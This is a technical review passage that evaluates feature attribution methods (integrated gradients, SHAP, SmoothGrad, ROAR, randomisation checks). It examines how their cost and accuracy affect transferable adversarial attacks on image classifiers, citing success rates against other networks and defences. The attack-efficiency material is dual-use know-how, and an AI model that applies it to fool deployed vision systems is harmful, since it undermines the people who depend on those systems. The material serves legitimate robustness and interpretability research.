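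The main objection to deletion tests is that the altered images look nothing like the training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore kept most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. A map can do well in a deletion test if removing the pixels it ranks highest causes the network to make errors, whether or not those pixels mattered in the intact photograph.

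The replacement colour also matters. IG with a black baseline divides among the pixels exactly the score lost when the whole image turns black, so a deletion test that paints pixels black suits it better than one that uses grey or blur.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid the problem of unfamiliar images. It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
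2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest attributions, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The table shows the accuracy in per cent after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower accuracy means that the map located more useful information. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each altered dataset to average out chance differences. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes. The third column gives the number of gradient evaluations needed for one map.

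| Ranking of pixels | Uses the network? | Gradient evaluations | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | – | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | no | 0 | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | no | 0 | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Raw gradient | yes | 1 | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| IG | yes | 25 | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | yes | 15 | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
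| SmoothGrad-Squared, IG | yes | 375 | 14.93 | 27.81 | 29.41 |

The gradient beat IG on all three datasets with a twenty-fifth of the computation, but both did worse than choosing pixels at random. This was partly because Hooker and colleagues sorted the signed values, so a pixel with a strongly negative attribution counted as the least important and stayed in the image. When they squared the values before sorting, both methods did slightly better than random.

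SmoothGrad-Squared computes a map for each of 15 noisy copies of the image, squares the maps and averages them. It did far better than anything else in the table, and it worked better with plain gradients than with IG. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did worse than a single gradient, so averaging many gradients doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

Hooker and colleagues did not test SHAP. Testing it with ROAR on ImageNet would require a map for each of 1.33 million images. With the 1,705 coalitions per image that OddSHAP used for its image network, that would take about 2.3 billion forward passes, and each map would have only 16 patches.

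### What ROAR measures instead

ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one the attribution map was computed for. It therefore measures how much information the removed pixels contain about the correct class, while an attribution is supposed to measure how much the original network used them.

Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features. Four carry a weak signal about the class, and all 16 share a much stronger source of noise. Their "worst possible" ranking puts the other 12 features first. However, a least-squares model fitted to these data gives those 12 features nonzero weights, because they help it subtract the shared noise from the signal. Removing them without retraining quickly lowers the model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues treat this drop as misleading, but the model did rely on those features. The drop disappears after retraining, because the model can cancel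 the noise using the remaining four features alone. So ROAR correctly shows that the 12 features aren't needed to predict the class, but wrongly implies that the original model didn't use them.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR also favours blurry maps. Using a dataset of 200 bird species, they removed 90% of each image at random in two ways, neither of which used any information about the network. The retrained network's accuracy was 61.95% when they removed scattered pixels and 5.33% when they removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can learn from the scattered pixels that remain, whereas a large rectangle can cover the whole bird.

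They then smoothed the attribution maps with two simple filters, a Gaussian blur and a maximum filter. Neither can add information about the network, because each receives only the map, yet the blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the maximum filter in 74. The figures were 78 and 76 for ROAD, a variant of ROAR that other researchers developed to remove a different bias. Across methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

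This weakens the case for SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tends to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread over the image, so some of its advantage may come from the shape of the removed area. The same caution applies to the ROAR results in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). IG did poorly there despite its axioms, while Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, did well.

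### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more modest test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A map that explains a trained network should change if random numbers replace the network's weights. They randomised an Inception v3 network block by block, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

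The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. The result for IG depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. On ImageNet, the signed curves for IG, gradient times input and the raw gradient coincided, so this test showed no difference between the three for an attack that uses only the signs.

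The outline comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$. Adebayo and colleagues explain it with a linear model. If the weights are random, the gradient is white noise, while IG is the original image multiplied by noise, and people can still recognise the picture. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this factor's effect in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, but also found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

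Passing the test is weak evidence of accuracy. Binder and colleagues proved that a map of random noise gets a nearly perfect result. Structural similarity, one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used, depends on the covariance between two maps, which is zero for independent noise. Gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps on this test.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good attribution map should keep some of its structure when a network's later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whatever its weights, so the lake should get a low attribution both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, the class scores themselves stayed correlated with the originals after a layer was randomised, because the network has connections that bypass that layer.

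Yona and Greenfeld (2021) also object, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained and a random network can both produce a map that shows the digit. They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network, and passed the test it had failed before. The randomisation test can detect a method that ignores the network, but it cannot rank the methods that pass. Neither study included SHAP.

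### Tasks with a known answer

Yona and Greenfeld also built tasks in which they knew what the map should highlight. In one, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on five kinds of object, including espressos, while five others, including baboons, were irrelevant. A network that learned the task should therefore rely on the espresso and ignore the baboon. The network reached about 77% accuracy, and in the examples shown, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso. In a similar task with digits and geometric shapes, both methods highlighted whichever object the network had learned to classify.

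This is better evidence than a deletion curve, because it involves no damaged images. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and did not test IG or SHAP. The correct answer is also known only for whole objects, so we can say that the espresso matters but not how much credit each of its pixels deserves.

Planting the answer in the data can also penalize an attribution method for being correct, as Hooker and colleagues' 16 features illustrate. A feature that is useless for predicting the class by itself can still matter to the model because it cancels noise in another feature. A method that gives it credit describes the model correctly but scores badly if the planted answer counts only features related to the class.

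A safer way is to write down the model, as in the earlier example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where IG and the Shapley value give the only feature full credit and the gradient gives it none. Such cases favour IG and SHAP over the gradient for measuring contributions, but they don't show which of the two is more accurate, since IG and SHAP differ only when features interact.

### When IG and SHAP are no better than a guess

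Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that any complete and linear method, including IG and SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing on questions about how a model behaves near an input. The reason is easiest to see with a single pixel. Suppose its value is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and the score is one of these two functions:

$$A(x) = 2x, \qquad B(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.4 \\ 1.2 - 2(x - 0.4) & \text{if } x > 0.4 \end{cases}$$

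Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the pixel's actual value, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both cases. But slightly darkening the pixel lowers $A$ and raises $B$. The gradient shows this difference, since it is 2 for $A$ and −2 for $B$.

The attribution is the same for both functions, so someone who sees only the attribution and guesses whether the score rises or falls with the pixel's value will guess "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both. The guess is right with probability $p$ for $A$, where the score rises, and $1 - p$ for $B$, where it falls. Its average accuracy over the two functions is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

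The problem remains with more features, because we can add the same function of the other features to $A$ and $B$. IG and SHAP are linear and assign a pixel zero attribution for terms that do not involve it, so the pixel's attribution stays at 1. The problem also remains if we average over many baselines, because we can change $B$ away from the input until its average output over the baselines matches that of $A$.

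The theorem applies only to classes of models rich enough to contain both kinds of function. Neural networks qualify because their slope can change in many places, but linear models don't, since their slope is the same everywhere and the attribution reveals it. The theorem also assumes that the user has no information besides the attribution.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often trained networks behave like $B$. Huang and Kong's results give some idea. They found that IG and the gradient agree in sign for 68% of pixels, so IG carries some information about the local direction but has the wrong sign for almost a third of the pixels. The theorem does not apply to the raw gradient or SmoothGrad, which are not complete. It also does not count against IG and SHAP as measures of contribution, because the pixel in the example did contribute 1 to both scores.

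IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, and these two properties are why it can miss the local slope. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

An attacker needs to know how the network behaves near the original image. With a limit of 16/255, no pixel may change by more than about 6% of the brightness range. IG with a black baseline uses gradients from much further away, at points along the line from black to the photograph. If the photograph contains a white pixel, only the last 6% of that line lies within the limit, so only two of 20 evenly spaced interpolation points are images the attacker could use. The other 18 gradients come from darker images outside the limit.

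*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for much simpler functions. Even with a single group of correlated features, one number per feature cannot capture how the model behaves, though one number per group can. The minimum and the maximum illustrate the problem, since they have identical Shapley values at $(1, 1)$ but respond differently when a feature is removed.

### How often methods disagree

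Different methods often rank the features of the same input quite differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

Low agreement means that the choice of method can determine which features an attacker selects or a user believes were responsible. It does not prove that most of the methods are wrong. The gradient and IG, for example, should disagree wherever a score has levelled off, because they measure different things.

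Correlated features make rankings unreliable even within a single method. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of the others. (Completeness here is a property of the ranking, not the requirement that attributions add up to the score.) For a collinear pair, which feature ranks higher is effectively a coin toss. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble as a remedy. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly collinear, so small differences in rank between them deserve little trust.

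### Which method suits which question

IG or SHAP is a reasonable choice for finding out what contributed to a score, but the raw gradient is not, because it can be zero for a feature that accounts for the whole score. This conclusion rests mostly on definitions and small examples. Benchmarks on real networks give it little support, but they do not contradict it either, because their main results depend on the replacement colour, the sign or the blurriness of the map. For a rough ranking of pixels, there is little evidence that IG justifies its 25 or more gradient evaluations. LRP did better than IG in several removal tests, and SmoothGrad-Squared did better than IG in ROAR with less computation.

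The gradient is the right starting point for predicting the effect of a slight change. It takes one evaluation and is exact for a sufficiently small change wherever the score is smooth. It becomes unreliable when the change is large enough to cross a bend in the function. In the example, darkening the pixel from 0.5 to 0.4 raises $B$, as the gradient predicts, but darkening it further lowers $B$ again. You can find that bend by recomputing the gradient after each step or by running the model on the altered input, but not from an attribution measured from a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely, then answering it by evaluating the model repeatedly.

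## What does an attribution cost inside an attack, and what reduces it?

When an attack computes a new attribution at every step, IG multiplies the work of an ordinary gradient attack by the number of interpolation points, and methods that remove one pixel value at a time multiply it by tens of thousands or more. Several techniques avoid much of this work, but some of them rely on the input staying the same or nearly the same, and an attack changes it at every step.

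### The cost formula

Suppose that an attack has $T$ steps and that each attribution takes $m$ gradient evaluations and $p$ forward passes. One gradient evaluation takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total cost in gradient evaluations is roughly

$$C = T\left(m + \frac{p}{2}\right)$$

The table applies this to a ten-step attack on one colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values.

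| Attribution at each step | Network calls per step | Calls in ten steps | Equivalent gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 gradient evaluation | 10 | 10 |
| IG, 30 points | 30 gradient evaluations | 300 | 300 |
| Occlusion of every value | 150,529 forward passes | 1.5 million | 750,000 |
| Shapley sampling of every value, 100 orderings | 15 million forward passes | 150 million | 75 million |
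| Occlusion of 50 regions | 51 forward passes | 510 | 255 |
| Shapley values of 50 regions, 2,000 coalitions | 2,000 forward passes | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The computation for IG is manageable for a single image but grows quickly in a full experiment. Huang and Kong used up to 100 steps with 30 points each, or up to 3,000 gradient evaluations per image. They tested 5,000 images, so one setting of one attack required up to 15 million.

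*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) reports timings for RISE, a removal method that feeds a network thousands of randomly masked copies of an image. With ResNet-50 on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card, 8,000 copies took about 62 seconds, or about 130 forward passes per second. At that rate, the attack would take over three hours per image with occlusion of every value, about 13 days with Shapley sampling of every value, and two and a half minutes with Shapley values of 50 regions. Newer cards are much faster, but the ratios between these times stay the same.

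### What is lost by dividing the image into regions

Dividing the image into 50 regions makes removal methods practical, and occlusion then takes slightly less compute than IG. However, each region covers about 1,000 pixels, or 3,000 input values, which all get the same attribution. If an attacker uses the sign of that attribution as the direction of a step, all 3,000 values move the same way.

A linear model shows how much this can weaken a step. Suppose a region has 3,000 values whose weights are the same size but have random signs. An attacker who moves each value in its own best direction shifts the score by 3,000 times the effect of one value. If all the values move in the same direction, most of their effects cancel, and the typical shift is only about 44 times the effect of one value, or 1.5% as much. Gradients of real networks are not completely random within a region, so the loss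 may be smaller, but they are noisy enough to make it serious. Region attributions are therefore more useful for choosing where to alter an image than for choosing how to alter it.

Sampling also adds error. With 50 regions, 2,000 forward passes are enough for 40 random orderings, which cover at most 2,000 of the more than a quadrillion possible coalitions. If a region's contribution varies between orderings with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of its average is $s/\sqrt{40}$, or about $0.16s$. If a region's true Shapley value is closer to zero than that, its estimate may easily have the wrong sign. Regression-based estimators such as KernelSHAP usually do better with the same number of passes, but they can't recover detail within a region.

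### Total work and elapsed time

The formula measures computation, not running time. An attack's steps must run in sequence because each starts from the image the previous one produced. But within a step, a graphics processor can handle the 30 points of IG as one batch. A ten-step attack with IG then takes ten rounds, the same as with the raw gradient, and each round takes only a little longer if the processor has enough spare capacity.

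This parallelism uses more memory. A gradient evaluation keeps each layer's output in memory until the backward pass has used it, so processing 30 points at once takes about 30 times as much memory for these outputs as processing one. An attacker with less memory can process the points in three groups of ten and add up the gradients, which gives the same attribution in three rounds. Occlusion and Shapley sampling allow larger batches because they need only forward passes and can discard each layer's output once later layers have used it. But thousands of masked copies still fill a graphics card, and Qi and colleagues name memory and time as drawbacks of RISE.

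Batching the points also saves much less time when there are many images to attack, because the attacker could fill the same batch with 30 different photographs and compute one raw gradient for each. Once the processor is fully occupied, elapsed time rises in proportion to total work, so IG with 30 points takes about 30 times as long as a raw gradient.

### Computing the attribution once

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to calculate the attribution once, for the original image, and reuse it throughout the attack. If the attack still computes an ordinary gradient at each step, the number of gradient evaluations falls from $mT$ to $m + T$. With $m = 30$ points and $T = 10$ steps, that is 40 evaluations instead of 300. With 300 steps, which is common in attacks that aim for a particular wrong class, it is 330 instead of 9,000.

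This is reasonable when the attribution only selects which pixels to alter. The ranking is based on the original image, so it gets less accurate as the image changes, but the new gradient computed at each step still gives the right direction. An attacker can also recompute the ranking occasionally. Doing so once, halfway through a ten-step attack, raises the total to 70.

There is no point in reusing the attribution as the direction of each step, because if the signs never change, ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$ add up to exactly one step of size $\epsilon$. Huang and Kong tested both single-step and iterated attacks with a limit of 0.05 on each pixel's change. A single step with IG took 30 gradient evaluations and fooled the other networks 41% of the time on average, while 50 steps with a new IG each time took 1,500 evaluations and fooled them 52% of the time.

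### Updating half of the attribution

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, compute the expensive part of an attribution once and update the rest at every step. Their attack, NAA, divides the score among the neurons of a middle layer instead of the pixels. If $y_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ and $\alpha$ again measures the position on the line from a black image to the photograph, the neuron's attribution is

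$$A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial y_j}\cdot\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The first factor is how strongly the score responds to the neuron, and the second is how fast the neuron's output changes along the line. One backward pass gives the first factor for all neurons at once. The second involves the derivative of each neuron with respect to every pixel, which takes a separate backward pass per neuron. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this requires nearly a million gradient operations for each point on the line.

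They avoid this by assuming that the two factors have zero covariance, which means that the score is neither more nor less sensitive to a neuron where the neuron changes quickly. The average of the product is then the product of the averages. The average rate of change is simply the neuron's total change from the black image, so with $n$ points $x_k$ on the line,

$$A_j \approx (y_j - y'_j)\cdot w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S}{\partial y_j}(x_k)$$

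where $y'_j$ is the neuron's output for the black image. This takes one gradient evaluation per point.

The assumption can fail when a score levels off. Suppose a neuron's output rises at a rate of 2 on the first half of the line, where the score's derivative with respect to it is 1, and both the rate and the derivative are 0 on the second half. The exact attribution is the average of their product over the line, which is 1. The approximation multiplies the neuron's total change of 1 by the average derivative of 0.5 and gives 0.5. If the neuron rises steadily along the whole line, the approximation is exact.

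The million backward passes can be avoided without the assumption, because the forward passes already compute each neuron's output at every point, and the differences between neighbouring points approximate its rate of change. The product form is useful in an attack because it separates the weights $w_j$ from the neurons' current outputs. NAA computes the weights once on the original image, using 30 points. Each of its ten steps then lowers the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j(y_j - y'_j)$, where $y_j$ are the neurons' outputs on the altered image. The gradient of this sum needs only the layers up to the middle one, so the whole attack takes less computation than 40 full gradient evaluations.

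The direction of each step therefore depends on the current image, but the weights stay fixed, so as the attack proceeds they describe how the network used its neurons on an image that is no longer the input. Zhang and colleagues also argue, on indirect evidence, that the zero-covariance assumption helps transfer because it makes the attack depend less on how the surrogate's earlier and later layers work together.

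### Using fewer points

An attacker who computes a completely new attribution at every step can save computation by making each one less precise. The usual advice to use 20 to 300 points for IG is meant to make the attributions add up correctly. But a sign step uses only their signs, and a small numerical error changes the sign only of attributions close to zero.

When Huang and Kong varied the number of points from 20 to 70, the average transfer success rate stayed between 33.3% and 33.9%, with no trend. More points helped slightly in a version that adds random kinks to the line, where success rose from 53.0% with 20 points to 56.9% with 200, for ten times the computation. Using 20 points instead of 30 thus saves a third of the computation with almost no loss in success rate. They did not test fewer than 20 points, so the minimum is unknown.

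Placing the points better helps less. Moving each point from the end of its interval to the middle takes no extra computation, and it halves the largest possible error from a jump in the gradient along the line, as happens in ReLU networks. Using the model to find better points usually takes more computation than it saves. With Zhuo and Ge's IG² method, a ten-step attack with 30 points and one reference image would need 600 gradient evaluations instead of 300, and 300 consecutive rounds instead of ten.

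### One random point per step

The number of points can be cut to one if a different point is used each time. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) used this in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* to train networks with a penalty on their attributions, for instance to give neighbouring pixels similar attributions. They cite earlier work in which penalising ordinary IG made training take up to 30 times as long.

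Erion and colleagues' solution was to use expected gradients with one random baseline and one random point per training step, which takes a single additional gradient. This gives a very poor estimate of the attribution for any one input, but the errors largely average out over thousands of small training steps. In one pass through the data, every training image also serves as a baseline once. Showing someone an explanation takes more samples, and they used 100 for the heat maps in their paper.

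An attack could do the same with a fixed black baseline. At each step it would compute one gradient, on a copy of the current image scaled to a random brightness, so a ten-step attack would need only ten gradient evaluations. The black baseline also avoids the flipped signs that random baselines would cause.

Errors average out much less over ten steps than over thousands, and the sign function makes this worse. Suppose a pixel's derivative averages 1 over the line, with a standard deviation of 2 and a normal distribution. The derivative at a single random point has the right sign 69% of the time. If the attack takes the sign at every step, some steps undo others, and the pixel moves only 38% as far as it would with exact IG. Averaging before taking the sign works better, because the average of ten points has the right sign 94% of the time.

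Momentum does roughly this by adding earlier gradients to the current one before the sign step. A momentum attack with random points would therefore start with noisy directions that become more reliable towards the end. The saving still applies when the input changes, because each gradient is computed on the image as it is at that step, although the earlier gradients in the sum are slightly out of date. Erion and colleagues demonstrated the saving only for training. In an attack, the method would be hard to distinguish from the familiar technique of data augmentation, because computing gradients on randomly darkened copies is a simple form of it.

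### Getting more out of each attribution

Another approach is to take fewer steps and make each one count. Qi and colleagues did this in I-GOS, which produces explanations rather than attacks. It looks for a small mask that lowers the score as much as possible when the masked part of the photograph is blurred. If $M$ is 1 where the photograph $x$ stays visible and 0 where its blurred copy $\tilde{x}$ replaces it, I-GOS minimises

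$$F(M) = S\big(x \odot M + \tilde{x}\odot(1 - M)\big) + \lambda_1\|1 - M\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The second term keeps the blurred area small, and the third, called total variation, keeps the mask smooth.

Each step uses the average gradient over 20 points between the current mask and a completely blurred image, without multiplying it by the difference from the baseline. Since this direction is expensive, I-GOS tries to move as far along it as it can:

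1. Start with a large step size $a$.
2. Move the mask to $M - aG$, where $G$ is the averaged gradient plus the gradient of the two penalty terms, and run the network forwards.
3. Accept the step if $F$ has fallen by at least $a\beta\|G\|^2$, where $\beta$ is 0.0001.
4. Otherwise reduce $a$ and try again, until it reaches a lower limit.

This procedure is a backtracking line search. Each attempt takes only a forward pass, which uses much less compute than the 20 gradient evaluations that produced the direction.

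I-GOS needed 13 steps on average, or about 260 gradient evaluations plus the forward passes. An older method that optimises the same kind of mask with ordinary gradients could take up to 500 steps. On ResNet-50 at full resolution, I-GOS took 6.1 seconds per image and the older method took 17.0. It isn't clear how much of the speedup comes from the line search. When Qi and colleagues replaced it with a fixed step size, the masks got slightly worse on both deletion and insertion tests, but this comparison didn't measure the time saved.

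They also prove that the averaged gradient sometimes adds nothing. If the score is a quadratic function and the baseline is its minimum, averaging over $n$ points gives the ordinary gradient multiplied by $(n+1)/2n$. With 20 points, the average has the same direction as the ordinary gradient and 0.525 times its length, but takes 20 gradient evaluations instead of one. Averaging can help only when the function has a more complicated shape.

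A line search works on a changing input because it follows a new attribution each time. It suits typical image attacks less well, because each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$. That leaves little room for long steps, so a line search could at best reduce ten steps to a few. It would also choose the step that works best on the surrogate, which may not transfer best. I-GOS uses blurring, noise and low resolutions to avoid adversarial masks, so we can infer little from its running time about how fast a search for adversarial changes would be.

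### Reusing layer outputs between steps

Consecutive images in an attack hardly differ, so the network repeats almost the same calculation at each step. Hou and colleagues measured this in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At first, the values entering the first layer changed by 1.2% from one step to the next, and those entering the 17th layer by 46.7%. Three steps later, the changes had fallen to 0.7% and 12.0%.

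The Spiking-PGD attack compares each layer's input with its input at the previous step. If the relative change is below a threshold, the layer skips its computation and returns its previous output. Because this stored output does not depend on the current image, its derivative is zero. Spiking-PGD therefore passes the gradient backwards through the layer's weights as if the layer had just computed its output.

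For the same amount of computation, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than PGD, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on three image datasets, especially when computation was limited. Hou and colleagues also used it for adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, gradually lowering the threshold from 0.1 to zero. The network's accuracy under attack fell sharply between epochs 25 and 50 but later recovered. The final result was close to that of training with ordinary PGD and took less than 30% of the computation.

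Computation here means the share of operations carried out in full, not the time in seconds. The repaired gradient still has to pass backwards through every layer. If the backward pass takes as long as the forward pass, skipping all forward calculations would save only half the time. The rule also compares each step only with the one before it, so many small changes can add up without ever reaching the threshold. If this happens in the first layer, all later layers receive old values too.

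Hou and colleagues applied this to attacks with raw gradients, but it should also work with IG. With a black baseline, the point at 30% brightness changes by 30% as much as the photograph between two attack steps, but its pixel values are also 30% as large, so the relative change is the same at every point on the line. The attack would have to store the layer outputs for each of the 30 points, so it would need about 30 times as much memory for them. The method works best when the input changes slowly, so the savings were larger with a limit of 2/255 than with 8/255.

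### Networks that learn to output Shapley values

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) makes Shapley values fast enough to recompute at every step of an attack, which none of the methods above does. It trains a second network, the explainer, that takes an image and outputs the Shapley values of its regions in one forward pass. Computing correct Shapley values for thousands of training images would be far too slow, so FastSHAP trains the explainer without them.

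The training uses the same regression as KernelSHAP. At each step, it draws a random image $x$, a random class and a random coalition $C$, and adjusts the explainer's outputs $\phi_i$ to reduce

$$\Big(v(C) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in C}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

The outputs for the regions in the coalition should add up to the change in the score when only those regions are present. KernelSHAP solves this regression from scratch for every image, while FastSHAP solves it for all images together, so what it learns from one image helps with similar ones. Jethani and colleagues prove that an explainer that minimises the average error outputs exact Shapley values if its outputs have the right total and the network is flexible enough.

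They tested it with a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. For the last two columns of the table, they ranked the parts of each image by attribution, then removed or kept the highest-ranked ones and measured how often a classifier still gave the original prediction. Those columns give the areas under the resulting curves.

| Method | Minutes for 1,000 images | Removing the top regions (lower is better) | Keeping the top regions (higher is better) |
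|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| IG | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Deep SHAP | 6.01 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,089.50 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

FastSHAP was 23 times as fast as IG and about 27,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP, and its rankings were at least as good as theirs. On datasets with 12 to 96 features, where the correct values can be estimated closely, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500.

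The table leaves out the 146 minutes of training. The explainer makes up this time after about 135 attributions (14 ten-step attacks) compared with KernelSHAP, and after about 166,000 attributions (16,600 ten-step attacks) compared with IG. Once it is trained, ten attributions take only ten forward passes, which is less computation than ten raw gradients. But the explainer outputs just 14 by 14 values, one for each square of 256 pixels, so it has the same problem as other region methods in choosing a direction for each pixel. It also explains only the model it was trained for. That doesn't matter if the attacker has a fixed surrogate, but the explainer would soon be out of date in adversarial training, where the model keeps changing.

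### Why a learned explainer may fail during an attack

An explainer can produce a new attribution for every altered image, but the attribution is not guaranteed to be correct. The proof by Jethani and colleagues covers only images that follow the same distribution as the training data, where adversarial examples practically never occur. The training error does not determine what the explainer should output for adversarial examples, and good results on ordinary test photographs do not show that it will handle them well.

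Suppose an attack lowers the score of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.1, while the image still looks the same to a person. The true Shapley values must now sum to 0.8 less, assuming the score with all regions absent is unchanged. The explainer may still return the map of the original photograph, so the attacker unknowingly reuses an old attribution, or its output may change arbitrarily. In the image experiments, the explainer and the classifier both started from the same pretrained ResNet-50, so changes designed to disturb one could easily disturb the other. These possibilities are inferences from how the method works, and Jethani and colleagues evaluated it on ordinary images from the datasets it was trained on.

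An attacker can detect some of these failures by comparing the sum of the explainer's outputs with the actual change in the score, which takes at most two forward passes. FastSHAP has an optional correction that spreads any difference evenly over the regions. In the example, if the explainer doesn't react at all, the correction subtracts 0.8/196, or about 0.004, from each region's attribution. This corrects the total but leaves the ranking of the regions unchanged.

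The obvious remedy is to train the explainer on attacked images too. Adding them is easy because FastSHAP doesn't need correct attributions for its training images, only the model's scores for different coalitions. But an attack guided by the explainer produces different images each time the explainer changes, so the attacker would have to alternate between generating attacks and retraining the explainer, much as in adversarial training. That would use up part of the computation the explainer was supposed to save.

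## Do image attacks get stronger when an attribution replaces the gradient?

Replacing the gradient with integrated gradients makes transfer attacks stronger, but the gain seems to come from averaging gradients over altered copies of the image. Integrated gradients only darkens the copies, and other alterations work much better. Attacks using SHAP values beat a simple gradient attack on three of four datasets, but the comparison did not control the size of the changes to the images.

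Plain I-FGSM already fools an undefended surrogate on almost every image, so any real benefit has to show up on other networks.

### Stepping against integrated gradients

Huang and Kong's transferable attack based on integrated gradients (TAIG), introduced earlier, steps against the sign of IG, using a black baseline and 30 interpolation points. That sign matches the raw gradient's for 68% of values, so TAIG is only loosely a gradient attack. The derivation that presents it as one leaves out the bends in a ReLU network.

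A second version randomizes the straight line by shifting each of its 30 points by random noise, up to the perturbation limit. The signs then match the raw gradient's for only 58% of values, but the attack transfers much better.

Huang and Kong compared both versions with three other attacks, giving each the same number of gradient evaluations. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average success rate on five other networks, in per cent:

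| Attack | Limit 4/255, 600 evaluations | Limit 8/255, 1,500 evaluations | Limit 16/255, 3,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM | 10.7 | 26.0 | 56.0 |
| Variance tuning | 13.2 | 29.6 | 58.2 |
| TAIG, straight path | 13.6 | 33.3 | 63.8 |
| LinBP | 15.6 | 45.4 | 85.1 |
| TAIG, random path | 22.0 | 53.7 | 88.2 |

The scale-invariant method (SIM), variance tuning and LinBP all modify the gradient without using an attribution. SIM averages gradients over darkened copies of the image. Variance tuning corrects each gradient using the gradients at random points nearby. LinBP runs the forward pass as usual but skips the derivatives of some ReLUs in the backward pass, as if those layers were linear.

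IG with a straight path beats SIM and variance tuning but clearly loses to LinBP. IG with a random path beats all of them on average, although LinBP was slightly better on one of the five networks. But LinBP had already reached 85.1% with 300 evaluations, and the random path needs ten times as many to gain three percentage points.

Attacks given the same number of evaluations may not make equally good use of them. SIM used five copies per step, so it could reach 3,000 evaluations only by taking more steps. It had already reached 52.1% after 100 steps, or 500 evaluations, and six times as many evaluations added less than four points. TAIG instead used 30 copies per step, which is probably a better use of the evaluations.

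The random path also did well in other settings. With VGG19 as the surrogate, it succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the best version of LinBP, which depends heavily on the layer where the modified backward pass starts. Huang and Kong also tested six defences, most of which clean or distort an image before classifying it. Success rates against them averaged 28.6% for SIM, 34.8% for the straight path, 45.2% for LinBP and 70.8% for the random path. When attacks aimed for a particular wrong class with a limit of 0.1, the random path succeeded 26.0% of the time, LinBP 10.1% and the straight path 5.2%.

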